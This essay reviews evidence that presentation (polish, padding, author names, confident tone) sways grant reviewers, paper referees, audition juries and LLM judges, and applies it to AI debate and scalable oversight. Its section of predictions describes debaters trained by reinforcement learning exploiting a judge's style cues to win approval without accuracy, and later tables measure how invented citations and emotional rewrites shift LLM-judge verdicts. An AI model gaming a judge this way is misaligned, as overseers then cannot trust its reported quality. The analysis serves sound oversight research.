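None of these studies can fully separate the effect of the writing from that of the project. Feld, Lines and Ross (2023), in *Writing Matters*, separated the two in an experiment, using economics papers rather than grant proposals. They collected 30 papers by PhD students in New Zealand and had two professional editors spend a total of six hours on each. The editors had no training in economics and were told not to change the content. Thirty economists then each judged five of the original papers and the edited versions of five others, without knowing about the editing.

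The economists rated the edited papers 0.2 standard deviations higher than the originals, or 0.4 points on a scale from 0 to 10. They put their chance of accepting a paper for a conference at 59 percent for the originals and 8.4 percentage points higher for the edited versions. They also thought the edited papers were 4.1 percentage points more likely to get into a good journal. The gain in conference acceptance was about 11 points for papers that were originally badly written and 6 for well-written ones, but this difference was not statistically significant.

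Part of this effect may occur because hurried readers learn more about the research from the edited version. Economists spent a median of 4.5 minutes on a paper. The editors concentrated on titles, abstracts and introductions, and made sure that each abstract stated the question, the method and the main findings. Feld and colleagues consider good writing part of a paper's quality and doubt that referees should ignore it.

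Judges don't always prefer clearer writing. Feld and colleagues cite an experiment by Armstrong (1980), who rewrote the conclusions of four management papers and found that experts preferred the versions that were harder to read. Armstrong's sample was much smaller than theirs, and he did the editing himself.

Padding is a cleaner test, since it adds words without making anything easier to find. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2023) reports such a test at NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine learning conference. The researchers lengthened ten reviews of submitted papers from an average of 268 words to 755 without adding anything useful. They turned headings into sentences, copied in the paper's own abstract, and repeated points the reviewer had already made. Then 458 people who had reviewed for the conference or supervised its reviewers each rated either the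 short or the long version of one review.

The padded reviews averaged 4.29 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.73 for the originals. When one person rated the padded version and another rated the original, the padded version scored higher 64 percent of the time, counting ties as half. Padding raised ratings for completeness the most, even though it added no new content. The more senior evaluators also preferred the padded versions. LLM judges similarly favor longer text.

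This is a presentation effect in the strict sense, and it appeared in people who regularly assess research. However, the ratings had no consequences, and the evaluators had not reviewed the papers themselves. Someone who knew the paper well might be less swayed by the padding.

### How clearly reviewers see the science

Grant panels detect quality. Among 137,215 research project grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008, a reviewer score one standard deviation worse was associated with 7 percent fewer publications and 15 percent fewer citations. These figures compare grants in the same field and year whose applicants had similar publication records, institutions and careers, so the scores reflected something that a CV could not show. Adjusting for earlier NIH grants, a rough proxy for skill at writing proposals, barely changed the estimates.

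However, among applications that scored in the top 20 percentiles, the score accounts for only about 1 percent of the variation in later productivity. A real tendency can show up in averages over tens of thousands of grants and still be nearly useless for choosing between two good proposals.

Reviewers also disagree a great deal. Researchers usually measure agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications rather than from the reviewers and the circumstances. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, cite single-reviewer figures of 0.17 to 0.37 at the NSF and 0.26 at the Austrian Science Fund. A common standard for good reliability is 0.75. With single-reviewer figures this low, a funder would typically need 6 to 15 reviewers per application to reach it.

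In 134,991 reviews for four Norwegian funders, only 3 percent of the variation in disagreement came from reviewers who habitually disagreed with their colleagues, so replacing them would help little. Reviewers whom funders had chosen for their expertise disagreed slightly more than general panel members. This may be because experts notice different things, but it gives little reason to expect specialists to read the science more consistently.

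Reviewers agree least about whether the best applications deserve funding, which is where agreement matters most. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on 81 to 82 percent of the weaker applications but only 33 to 35 percent of the best.

A noisy reading of the science leaves more room for delivery, because a sensible judge relies more on secondary cues when the main evidence is poor. Suppose that merit varies across applications with a variance of 1, and that a reviewer's reading of the science has an error variance of 0.25. The reviewer also takes polished writing as a rough guide to merit, with an error variance of 4. The best estimate weights each source by its precision, which is one divided by its variance. The 1 in the denominator is the precision of what the reviewer knew about applications in general:

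Weight on polish = (1 ÷ 4) ÷ (1 + 1 ÷ 0.25 + 1 ÷ 4) ≈ 0.05

Now suppose that the science is much harder to judge, so that the error variance of the reading rises from 0.25 to 4:

Weight on polish = (1 ÷ 4) ÷ (1 + 1 ÷ 4 + 1 ÷ 4) ≈ 0.17

The weight on polish more than triples from the first case to the second, although polish is no more informative. The reviewer gives the science sixteen times as much weight as the polish in the first case and equal weight in the second. If reviewers' errors are independent, their readings of the science would correlate at 0.8 in the first case and 0.2 in the second, which is near the low end of the NSF figures.

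If polish is unrelated to merit, the resulting error is also more than three times as large when the science is hard to judge.

Low agreement among reviewers also limits how much writing style can explain their scores. All the reviewers of an application read the same text, so a style that appeals to everyone makes their scores more similar. With an intraclass correlation of 0.26, the science and any shared reaction to the style together account for only about a quarter of the variation in individual scores.

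Adding reviewers reduces the effect of independent errors on the average score, because one person's harsh reading offsets another's generous one. It doesn't reduce an error that all the reviewers share. If every reviewer gives a padded text half a point too much, the average of fifteen scores will also be half a point too high, yet the panel will look more reliable than a smaller one.

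## What does blinded review fix, and what does it leave?

Blinding removes identity cues, such as the author's name, but leaves style cues, such as polished prose. To tell which kind a reviewer is responding to, researchers can change one and keep the other the same. If the verdict changes, the reviewer is responding to the cue that was changed. Feld and colleagues tested style by having editors polish the prose of economics papers without changing the research. Other researchers have changed or hidden the name.

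### One paper, two names

Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, used a real finance manuscript by two economists at Chapman University. Vernon Smith had won the Nobel prize in 2002 and had about 54,000 citations. Sabiou Inoua was an early-career researcher with 42. A journal editor invited about 3,300 researchers to review the paper, and the manuscript they received named only Smith, only Inoua or nobody. The main comparison covers 313 reviewers whose invitations had not named an author:

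| Name on the manuscript | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision or accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65% | 25% | 10% |
| None | 48% | 28% | 24% |
| Smith | 23% | 19% | 59% |

Reviewers rated even the figures and tables as more appropriate when the paper carried Smith's name. A famous name might reasonably reassure a reviewer about things that are hard to check, such as how carefully the authors handled their data, but reviewers could see the figures and tables for themselves. Huber and colleagues compare the higher ratings to the halo effect, in which a good general impression raises ratings of particular features.

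Unknown authors may be judged less harshly when the invitation to review already names them. Reviewers who knew the paper was by Inoua when they agreed to review it were milder than those who learned his name later, and not significantly harsher than blinded reviewers. Smith still had an advantage when the invitation named him.

The experiment used one paper and one pair of names. Names can also suggest nationality or ethnic background, so fame may not explain the whole gap.

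### Blinding half the reviewers

Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, tested blinding on all 500 papers under review at a computer science conference. They randomly split the reviewers into two groups and showed only one group the authors' names and institutions. Each paper went to two reviewers from each group, though a few reviews never arrived.

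Reviewers who saw the names were more favourable to prestigious authors. Among papers that blinded reviewers rated equally good, the odds of a positive review from these reviewers were 1.63 times as high for papers with a famous author, 1.58 times for those from a top university and 2.10 times for those from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook. If an ordinary paper had a 30 percent chance of a positive review, an equally good one with a famous author would have a 41 percent chance, and one from those companies 47 percent.

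Papers with a female author had lower odds (0.78), but not significantly so. The disadvantage was statistically significant when Tomkins and colleagues combined this result with those of other studies, some of them observational.

The reviewers had some choice over what they read, because they bid for papers before the conference assigned them, and this complicates the comparison. Those who saw authors' names bid for 22 percent fewer papers and favoured top universities and companies. Some may have chosen a paper because they already admired the author's work.

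The measure of quality is also noisy. It averages the ratings of a paper's two blinded reviewers, and these pairs agreed only weakly (correlation 0.38). If famous authors write better papers and this average misses part of the difference, the other reviewers may have favoured those papers because they were better. The Nobel experiment avoids both problems because everyone in the main comparison accepted the same invitation and read the same paper.

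Prestige does not always help authors. Tomkins and colleagues describe an experiment by Rebecca Blank (1991), in which the *American Economic Review* randomly assigned 1,498 papers to blinded or ordinary review. Hiding names made no significant difference for authors at the top or bottom institutions, but authors at mid-ranked ones did better when reviewers knew who they were.

Peters and Ceci (1982) resubmitted twelve published papers to the same journals under invented names and obscure institutions. Editors or reviewers recognised three, and the journals rejected eight of the other nine. However, Peters and Ceci did not resubmit any papers under the original authors' names for comparison. Reviewers disagree so much that the journals might have rejected some of those too.

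### Redacted grant applications

Between 2000 and 2006, Black scientists were 55 percent as likely as white scientists to win NIH funding. *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers* (Nakamura, Mann and colleagues, 2021) tested whether hiding applicants' identities would narrow the racial gap in review scores. It used 400 real applications from Black scientists, 400 from white scientists with similar careers and earlier scores, and 400 from white scientists chosen at random. Three reviewers read the original version of each application, and three others read a version without names or institutions.

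On the NIH scale, where 1 is best and 9 is worst, the original applications averaged 4.13 for Black scientists and 3.89 for the matched white scientists. The redacted versions averaged 4.17 and 4.05. Redaction cut the gap by about half, almost entirely because white applicants' scores got worse.

This narrowing could be due to chance, since the planned test of whether redaction affected the two groups differently was not significant (p = 0.17). But a secondary analysis using the randomly chosen white applicants did find a significant difference.

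Nakamura and colleagues offer two explanations for the drop in white applicants' scores. Reputation may have inflated the original scores, or redaction may have damaged the applications, because the scientists wrote them expecting reviewers to know who they were. A leading expert in a technique might skip the details of the method, trusting their name to reassure reviewers. If this explains the drop, blinding would have little lasting effect, since applicants would learn to include the details.

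Hiding names did not change how reviewers responded to the writing. When a reviewer rated an application one point higher for being organised, well written and easy to follow, the overall score tended to be about half a point better. That is roughly twice the original gap between the matched groups. Some of this association may run the other way, since a reviewer who admires the science may also find the text clearer. Kolev and colleagues studied applications to the Gates Foundation, where reviewers never saw names, and linked much of the gender gap to word choice.

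### Auditions behind a screen

In the 1970s and 1980s, most major American orchestras began hiding musicians from the jury behind screens during auditions. Some also laid a carpet so that footsteps would not reveal a candidate's sex. In *Orchestrating Impartiality*, Goldin and Rouse (2000) collected audition records from eight orchestras, covering 7,065 musicians. Their study became famous for finding that a screen raised a woman's chance of advancing from certain preliminary rounds by 50 percent and her chance of winning the final severalfold.

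The raw figures point the other way. In preliminary rounds that led straight to a final, women were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to advance when there was a screen, and 1.2 points more likely when there was none. Goldin and Rouse suggested that screens had encouraged weaker female candidates to apply, although they could not show this directly. To hold ability constant, they looked at musicians who had played the same kind of round both with and without a screen:

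| Share who succeeded | Women, screen | Women, no screen | Men, screen | Men, no screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary, no semifinal | 28.6% | 19.3% | 20.2% | 22.5% |
| Semifinal | 38.5% | 56.8% | 36.8% | 29.5% |
| Final | 23.5% | 8.7% | 0% | 13.3% |

The rise from 19.3 to 28.6 percent is a relative increase of about 48 percent, close to the famous 50 percent. But the figures for women in finals come from only 40 attempts, with 4 successes in 17 with a screen and 2 in 23 without. In semifinals the screen seems to have hurt women, and Goldin and Rouse suggest that juries may have been deliberately advancing women when they could see them.

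After adjusting for the year, the instrument and other factors, Goldin and Rouse estimated that screens raised women's chances relative to men's by 11 percentage points in these preliminaries and 33 points in finals. Both estimates are less than two standard errors from zero. The estimated effect on being hired was about one point. None of the three meets the usual threshold for statistical significance. Goldin and Rouse acknowledged that some results were imprecise and relied on the overall weight of the evidence.

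Critics think this weight is small. *Orchestrating false beliefs about gender discrimination* argues that the only result in the adjusted analysis with a p-value below 0.05 would not remain significant after correcting for the number of tests. The statistician Andrew Gelman concluded that the data were too noisy for strong conclusions, according to The College Fix's *New research pokes holes in famous study on gender bias*. He also could not work out where the 50 percent came from. Goldin replied that it came from musicians who had done both blind and non-blind auditions, according to The Japan Times' *blind auditions help women succeed* (2019).

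Noisy data do not rule out an effect from screens, and two later studies suggest screens can matter. In *Orchestrating Even More Impartiality*, Fang and O'Flaherty (2020) found that orchestras hired about four times as many Asian musicians when they used screens, after allowing for the general rise over time. The researchers had no records of who auditioned, so more Asian musicians may simply have applied.

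Parodi, Périvier and colleagues (2024), in *Orchestrating Equality of Opportunities*, studied auditions for French orchestras. Juries that could see the candidates tended to choose women for instruments that mostly women play and men for those that mostly men play. With a screen, the pattern reversed. The screen helped women on some instruments and men on others, which an average over all auditions could hide.

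Together, these studies make it plausible that juries respond to what they see, but they do not support the claim that screens raise women's chances by 50 percent.

### How reviewers guess the author

Screens at orchestra auditions conceal identity better than removing the author's name from a paper does. Candidates typically play set excerpts for five to ten minutes, which leaves little room for a recognisable style. Goldin and Rouse contrast this with academic papers, where the prose, methods and citations can all reveal the author. Style can therefore affect a reader both by making the work seem better and by suggesting who wrote it.

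Tomkins and colleagues cite software that identified who wrote 40 to 50 percent of papers, and about 80 percent when the author had published at least 100 others. People often guess wrong. In the NIH experiment, reviewers correctly named the applicant or research group 22 percent of the time, although staff had spent two to eight hours redacting each application. Reviewers identified Black applicants as Black 28 percent of the time when they read the redacted applications, compared with 58 percent for the originals.

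Excluding reviews in which the reviewer correctly guessed who the applicant was barely changed the NIH results, so correct guesses do not explain why part of the gap remained.

If an early version of a paper is online, a reviewer can search for the title instead of guessing who wrote it. The American Economic Association abandoned blinded review in 2011, partly because it was difficult to keep authors anonymous.

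### When the name is worth knowing

A track record can be valid evidence. A scientist who has completed five difficult trials is probably more likely to complete a sixth, and the NIH asks reviewers to consider the investigators and their institution. About 28 percent of reviewers who read redacted applications disagreed that anonymous review could be fair, thorough and competent.

Removing a valid cue also makes a sensible judge rely more on the cues that remain. In the earlier example, a reviewer who found the science hard to judge gave polish a weight of about 0.17. If the same reviewer can also see a track record with an error variance of 1, and all the errors are independent, that weight falls:

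Weight on polish with the track record = (1 ÷ 4) ÷ (1 + 1 ÷ 4 + 1 ÷ 4 + 1 ÷ 1) = 0.10

Blinding therefore raises the weight the reviewer gives to polish by two thirds. It also raises the average squared error of the reviewer's estimate from 0.40 to 0.67, because the reviewer has less information.

This calculation assumes that the reviewer reads just as carefully in both cases, but blinding may encourage closer reading. When the Hubble Space Telescope's reviewers stopped seeing who had written each proposal, they had to examine the substance in more depth, according to The Japan Times. More observing time went to lesser-known institutions, and women's proposals did better than men's for the first time in 18 years of records. Other changes over the same period may have contributed to these results.

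The calculation also depends on the track record being an independent measure of merit, but past success partly reflects earlier reviewers' respect for a famous name. The sociologist Robert Merton called this the Matthew effect, in which well-known scientists get more credit than unknown ones for comparable work and become better known as a result. A reviewer who trusts the resulting CV therefore repeats some of that favouritism.

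None of these experiments followed the papers or projects to see which verdicts were right. They show that reviewers use identity, but not whether they would make better decisions without it.

### Anonymous debaters

Hiding identity deprives the judge of less useful information when the debaters are two copies of the same AI model. The copies have the same abilities and track record, so the judge could not use their names to work out which one is defending the true answer. If the judge sees only a transcript with the speakers labelled A and B, prestige and looks cannot influence the decision.

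Blinded review doesn't hide wording, length or apparent confidence. A debater can also suggest expertise by writing "as any cardiologist knows", even though the judge doesn't know who is speaking. Unlike musicians playing set excerpts, debaters choose their own words, so one of them can still win on style unless someone limits or rewrites what both sides say.

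## When is it reasonable to trust good delivery?

Good delivery can be useful evidence of good work when the substance is hard to check. How far to trust it depends on why the two go together, and on whether they still do when an AI does the writing.

### Arguments and shortcuts

Psychologists who study persuasion distinguish between working through a speaker's arguments and relying on cues. In *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, Chaiken (1980) described relying on cues as using simple rules, such as that experts are usually right. These rules save effort but produce more errors, so Chaiken expected people to use them when little depended on the answer. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo drew a similar distinction in the elaboration likelihood model, which they developed around the same time. In their model, people weigh the arguments when they are both motivated and able to,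 and otherwise rely more on cues.

Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, tested how motivation affects what persuades people. They played 145 students a recorded case for a compulsory exam before graduation. They told some students that the exam might start the following year and others that it would start in ten years. One version of the recording used statistics and other evidence, while another of the same length used opinions and anecdotes. The researchers attributed the case either to a high-school class or to a national commission chaired by a Princeton professor. Students who might have to take the exam responded mainly to the quality of the arguments, while those who would have left by then responded mainly to the supposed author.

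Chaiken found a similar pattern with likability. Students read an interview in which a university administrator praised or insulted undergraduates and then gave two or six arguments for a position. When students expected to discuss the topic later, six arguments persuaded them more than two did, and the administrator's likability made no difference. When they expected to discuss something else, the likable administrator persuaded them more, and the number of arguments made no difference.

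Petty and colleagues pointed out that the number of arguments can itself be a cue, since people may notice that a list is long without thinking about anything on it. The conference reviewers who rated padded reviews as more complete may also have noticed the length without thinking about the content.

Both experiments varied how much the students cared. Someone supervising a powerful AI system would presumably care a great deal, but might not be able to assess the arguments. A patient choosing between two treatments has every reason to think hard when doctors disagree about the statistics. But if the patient can't follow the dispute, thinking harder won't help much, and the patient may side with the more confident doctor. Scalable oversight would often put judges in the same position.

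### Easy prose and confident claims

Readers may also mistake ease of reading for quality. In *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, Oppenheimer (2006) took excerpts from graduate school application essays and replaced every noun, verb and adjective with the longest suitable word in a thesaurus. Stanford students each read one version and decided whether to admit the applicant. On a scale from -7 to 7 that combined their decision with their confidence in it, the original essays averaged 0.67 and the altered ones -2.1.

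The longer words might simply have made the prose clumsy, so Oppenheimer tried the reverse and replaced long words in a sociology dissertation abstract with shorter ones. Readers of the simplified version rated its author as more intelligent (4.80 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.26 for the original). In another experiment the words stayed the same, but an awkward font lowered the author's rating from 4.50 to 4.04.

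These results all point the same way, but each is weak. The experiments had between 27 and 85 participants, and the font result is significant only on a one-sided test. The test statistic for the admissions result gives a p-value of about 0.09, although Oppenheimer reports it as below 0.05.

The students may also have been penalising long words when these are a mildly good sign. Oppenheimer cites Pennebaker and King (1999), who found that students who used more long words in their assignments had higher SAT scores and exam grades. Specialists might react differently, because they find their own jargon easy to read and may take its absence as a sign that the writer is an outsider. That could help explain why Armstrong's management experts preferred the harder versions of the papers he rewrote.

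People sometimes correct for difficulty when they can see that the author is not to blame for it. Oppenheimer printed an essay on a printer low on toner, which left the text faint and streaky. Readers rated its author as more intelligent than readers of the clean copy did (5.0 against 4.0), apparently because they overcorrected. But awareness does not always help, and in the mock Skype interviews, raters favoured candidates with clear video by almost the same amount after a warning.

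MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney found that people also treat confidence as a sign of accuracy until they learn how well a speaker's confidence matches the facts. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), Elizabeth Tenney and three colleagues showed that such evidence can reverse a judgment. According to The Psychologist, people who read about two witnesses to a car accident at first believed the confident one more. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the unconfident one more credible.

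This penalty depends on how people express their confidence. Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019), in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, asked people to compare a confident and a cautious collaborator or adviser before and after learning how well each had performed. Confidence was an advantage at first. Once people learned of poor performance, they thought worse of those who had stated their confidence in words than of the cautious ones. But they still preferred those who had shown it through posture or tone of voice, unless the display was clearly tied to a claim that turned out to be false. Tenney and colleagues attribute the difference to plausible deniability, because speaking loudly doesn't commit a person to a specific level of certainty, such as being 95 percent sure.

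A written debate removes voice and posture, which should make overconfidence easier to punish. But a debater can still write in an assured tone without committing to anything the judge could check. The judge can also penalize only the errors they know about, so the opponent has to expose them convincingly. And a judge who overreacts to an error might reject a debater who is right about the main question but confidently wrong about a detail.

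### When polish is hard to fake

People's confidence is informative partly because a confident mistake can damage their reputation. The economist Michael Spence gave a general account of such signals in 1973. He argued that a signal can reveal quality if it is easier for good candidates to send than for bad ones.

Suppose a carefully written job application raises the expected value of applying by $50. Writing it costs a capable applicant $20 worth of effort and a weak applicant $80. Only the capable applicant will write one, so an employer can sensibly favour careful applications even if good writing is useless in the job. If a new tool reduces the cost to $1 for everyone, both applicants will send careful applications and the employer will learn nothing from the care.

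Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, looked for this kind of signalling on Freelancer.com, where employers advertise small coding jobs and workers apply with a price and a short proposal. Galdin says in the Tuck School of Business's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* that employers there receive about 60 applications within a few minutes. Galdin and Silbert used a language model to score how well each proposal was tailored to the job, from 0 to 18. They gave no credit for tailoring if the worker had copied the text almost unchanged from another application.

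Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, when prices ranged from $30 to $250. The average proposal was only 89 words long and took about a minute and a half to write, including the time spent reading the advertisement, so it could reveal little about coding ability. But employers were rewarding a fairly good sign of diligence, because workers who spent longer on their proposals wrote more tailored ones and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

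### How much accuracy depends on polish

A simple model shows how much a judge can gain or lose by trusting polish. Suppose a judge has to pick the better of two options, such as two applicants or two answers. The quality of each option, *q*, has a variance of 1. For each option, the judge sees an imperfect reading of the substance, *s = q + noise*, and a level of polish, *p = q + noise*. The noise terms are all independent, each with a variance of 1. The judge picks the option with the higher *s + p*, which is the best rule because both readings are equally reliable.

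If quality and noise follow normal distributions, the chance of picking the better option depends only on *r*, the correlation between an option's score and its quality:

Chance that the better option wins = 1/2 + arcsin(r) ÷ π

When polish is informative, the score is 2*q* plus two noise terms. The score's covariance with quality is 2 and its variance is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, so *r* is 2 ÷ √6, or about 0.82. At that correlation, the judge is right about 80 percent of the time.

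If both sides are equally polished, polish cancels out and only the reading of substance can separate them. If polish varies as much as before but no longer depends on quality, it acts as extra noise with a variance of 2:

| Polish | r | Chance that the better option wins |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on quality | 2 ÷ √6 ≈ 0.82 | 80% |
| Equal on both sides | 1 ÷ √2 ≈ 0.71 | 75% |
| Varies as before, unrelated to quality | 1 ÷ √4 = 0.50 | 67% |

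No judge can avoid the drop from 80 to 75 percent, because polish no longer carries any information. The further drop to 67 percent happens only because the judge still trusts polish, and a judge who ignored it would stay at 75 percent.

The judge is right less often if the weaker option is more polished. Suppose the two options are equally polished except that the weaker one gets an extra amount *c*, measured in standard deviations of quality. Then the better option wins with probability 1 − Φ(c ÷ 2)², where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The judge is right 52 percent of the time when the weaker option's advantage in polish is one standard deviation, and 29 percent when it is two.

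### AI writing and the lost signal

In April 2023, Freelancer.com introduced a tool that wrote a tailored proposal with one click. Proposals written with it averaged 11.9 on Galdin and Silbert's scale of tailoring, compared with 5.2 for proposals from before ChatGPT. Workers who spent longer on these AI-assisted proposals got lower scores, whereas those who spent longer had previously got higher ones.

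Proposal scores varied more after ChatGPT than before (a standard deviation of 4.6 instead of 3.0). Among hired workers, each extra point had gone with a 1.7-percentage-point higher chance of a five-star completion before ChatGPT, but afterwards the estimate was almost exactly zero. This pattern resembles the last row of the table, although Galdin and Silbert had results only for workers who were hired.

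The employers adjusted, unlike the judge in that row. The value they placed on a one-standard-deviation increase in tailoring fell from about $26 to $15. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied web-programming and internet-marketing jobs on the same site in *Signaling in the Age of AI*. They found that the correlation between tailoring and getting a reply fell by 52 percent after the tool appeared. The fall began in the first month and was larger among experienced employers. It also applied to proposals written without the tool, because employers could not tell which proposals had used it. The correlation between replies and workers' reputation scores rose by 22 percent.

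Researchers disagree about how much harm this did. Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which proposals carry no information, and found that employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or job completion in the five months after the launch, though they caution that long-term effects may differ. They also cite an earlier experiment by Emma Wiles and colleagues, in which writing software that did not use generative AI helped workers get jobs without making employers less satisfied.

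Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, explain why AI could make pitches either more or less informative about expertise. In their model, the quality of a pitch depends on the sender's effort, expertise and luck, plus a boost from AI that differs between senders. If experts gain much more from AI than others do, the gap between good and bad pitches widens and evaluators can pick out the experts more easily. If the boost is unrelated to expertise, it only adds noise. When expertise, luck and the boost have equal variance, for example, AI makes pitches more informative only if the correlation between expertise and the boost is above about 0.37.

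Cowgill and colleagues tested the model by having job candidates and entrepreneurs write pitches with and without ChatGPT, then asking evaluators to estimate each writer's expertise. Access to ChatGPT increased the evaluators' errors by 4 to 9 percent on average and made them more willing to pay for other evidence, such as background checks. But among writers from countries where English is not the main language, experts gained more from ChatGPT than non-experts, and evaluators judged this group more accurately. Without ChatGPT, clumsy English may have hidden the experts' knowledge.

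The model also allows for a polished pitch to become a bad sign, if weak candidates gain far more from AI than strong ones. Evaluators who realised this could use it. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, found a pattern of this kind in papers posted online before peer review. They used the wording of abstracts to identify probable AI assistance. Among papers from 2023 onwards, those with longer words and sentences were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024 if they showed no sign of AI, but less likely if they appeared AI-assisted. The same reversal occurred with promotional language, and in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference.

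Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI prose often disguises weak research, but their data can't establish this. Peer reviewers decide what gets published, so complex prose written without AI may have been a sign of better research, or it may have just impressed the reviewers. The detection method also misses authors who heavily revise the AI's text, so the papers it identifies may come from less careful authors. Or the reviewers may have recognised the AI's style and marked those papers down, whereas the Stanford students seem to have raised their ratings to allow for the faint printing.

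Some judges respond by looking for signals of effort that AI cannot easily supply. In *Labor market signals* (2026), recruiters who learned that applicants were using language models placed more value on good letters written by people. Kusumegi and colleagues expect journal editors to rely more on authors' reputations, much as the employers on Freelancer.com did. A judge comparing two anonymous copies of the same AI can rely on neither human authorship nor reputation.

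### Five predictions for AI debate

In a debate between AI systems, both sides can produce fluent, confident prose with almost no effort, whichever answer they defend. The mechanisms above suggest five predictions.

1. **Style cues will still matter in text.** An anonymous transcript still contains them, so rewriting a debater's argument in a different style should change some verdicts even when the evidence stays the same.

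2. **They will matter most where the judge cannot check the substance.** Suppose that the noise in the judge's reading of substance has a variance of 4 instead of 1. A judge who still believes that polish is informative should now give it four times as much weight as the substance. If polish is in fact unrelated to quality, this judge will be right 55 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for one who ignores it. A judge who could verify every claim would have no reason to use polish at all.

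3. **An evenly matched opponent will reduce the effect without removing it.** Two copies of a model write equally well on average, but one may still find a better phrase or a more vivid example in a particular debate. In the worked example, halving the spread of uninformative polish raises the judge's accuracy from 67 to 72 percent, still short of the 75 percent possible when polish cancels completely. An opponent can also point out overconfident errors. But matching the debaters' general ability does not guarantee that rhetoric helps both sides equally. If it helps the side defending the false answer more, that side will keep an advantage.

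4. **Training against a judge will exploit the judge's cues.** Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever wins, including an assured tone if the judge favours it. The model's approval rate could then rise without a matching rise in accuracy. Employers on Freelancer.com began to discount tailored proposals within a month. An LLM judge that stays fixed during training would go on rewarding the same cues until someone changed it.

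5. **Adding judges who share a bias will not help.** As with grant reviewers, more judges cancel out only the errors they don't share. When polish is unrelated to quality, even an unlimited panel would be right only 70 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for one judge. If the worse side has a fixed advantage of one standard deviation in polish, the panel does slightly worse than a single judge, 48 percent against 52. A single judge sometimes misreads the substance in the better side's favour by enough to outweigh the polish. An unlimited panel makes no such lucky mistakes, so the better side wins only when its lead in quality is larger than its opponent's lead in polish.

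## Are AI judges less swayed by presentation than people?

The newest AI judges hardly react to the order of the answers they compare, and they no longer reward padding. But tone, citations and confident framing still change many of their verdicts. It is hard to say whether people would do better, because few researchers have given people and AI judges the same task.

An LLM judge works from a prompt that specifies what to assess. In pairwise judging, the model reads a question and two answers and names the better answer. In single scoring, it reads one text and scores it, often using a rubric (a list of criteria). *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) uses a typical pairwise prompt. The prompt lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It also contains instructions to give a short explanation followed by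 a verdict, and to ignore the answers' order and length and the names of the assistants that wrote them.

### Measuring a judge's biases

Researchers test a judge for bias by changing something that should not affect the verdict and then asking for the verdict again. They might swap the order of the two answers, pad one, attach an invented citation or rewrite an answer in a more confident tone.

LLM judges sometimes change their verdicts when they receive the same prompt twice, so a changed verdict does not prove bias. Lukassen and colleagues therefore sent each original prompt twice and subtracted the rate of change on repetition from the rate when the presentation was altered. If a judge changes 4 verdicts in 100 on a plain repetition and 34 in 100 when one answer has an angry tone, the excess due to tone is 30 percentage points. They called a judge biased only if the excess was clearly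 above 5 points.

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues described three biases in LLM judges, which favoured answers in a particular position, longer answers and answers they had written themselves. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) cites studies of earlier models in which swapping the order of the answers changed 25 to 50 percent of verdicts.

People, like AI judges, can be swayed by length and formatting. Chatbot Arena ranks AI models by asking visitors to vote between two anonymous answers. In 2024 its operators introduced rankings that statistically adjust for length and for formatting such as headings and bold text, so that a model gains less from writing long, heavily formatted answers.

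### How judges changed between 2024 and 2026

Lukassen and colleagues ran the same tests on two older judges and five from 2026: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. The dataset marks one answer in each pair as better. The table shows how many verdicts in 100 each change altered, minus the number altered by repeating the test without the change.

| Change | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | 2026 judges |
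|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the order | 37 | 21 | 1–6 |
| Pad the worse answer | 16 | 2 | 0–3 |
| Pad the better answer | 7 | 4 | 10–19 |
| Claim that most people prefer the worse answer | 15 | 3 | 1–6 |
| Credit the worse answer to a stronger AI model | 10 | 6 | 1–6 |
| Add an invented citation to the worse answer | 13 | 12 | 9–32 |
| Add an invented citation to the better answer | 7 | 14 | 26–35 |
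| Rewrite one answer in an emotional tone | 17 | 30 | 29–38 |

The effect of order has almost disappeared in the 2026 judges, and claims about popularity or authorship have little influence on them. But they react more strongly than GPT-3.5 Turbo to several other changes, and in the opposite direction. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding and citations, while the 2026 judges penalise both. Penalising padding looks like good judgment when the worse answer is padded, but it leads the judge to choose the worse answer when the better one is padded.

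Some of these reactions may be sensible. A few of the invented citations were absurd, such as a remark about birds leaving the nest attributed to Nelson Mandela, and a careful reader would trust an answer less for including one. Lukassen and colleagues say that only a test with real citations could show whether the judges are wrong to be put off by citations.

The emotional rewrites raise a similar problem. Rewriting the better answer to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful cut the share of verdicts in its favour by 55 to 77 percentage points among the 2026 judges. One angry answer to a maths problem begins "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?" Both answers in each pair reached the correct result, and the better one was only clearer and more coherent. An angry rewrite may remove that advantage, so a judge that then prefers the other answer is not necessarily wrong.

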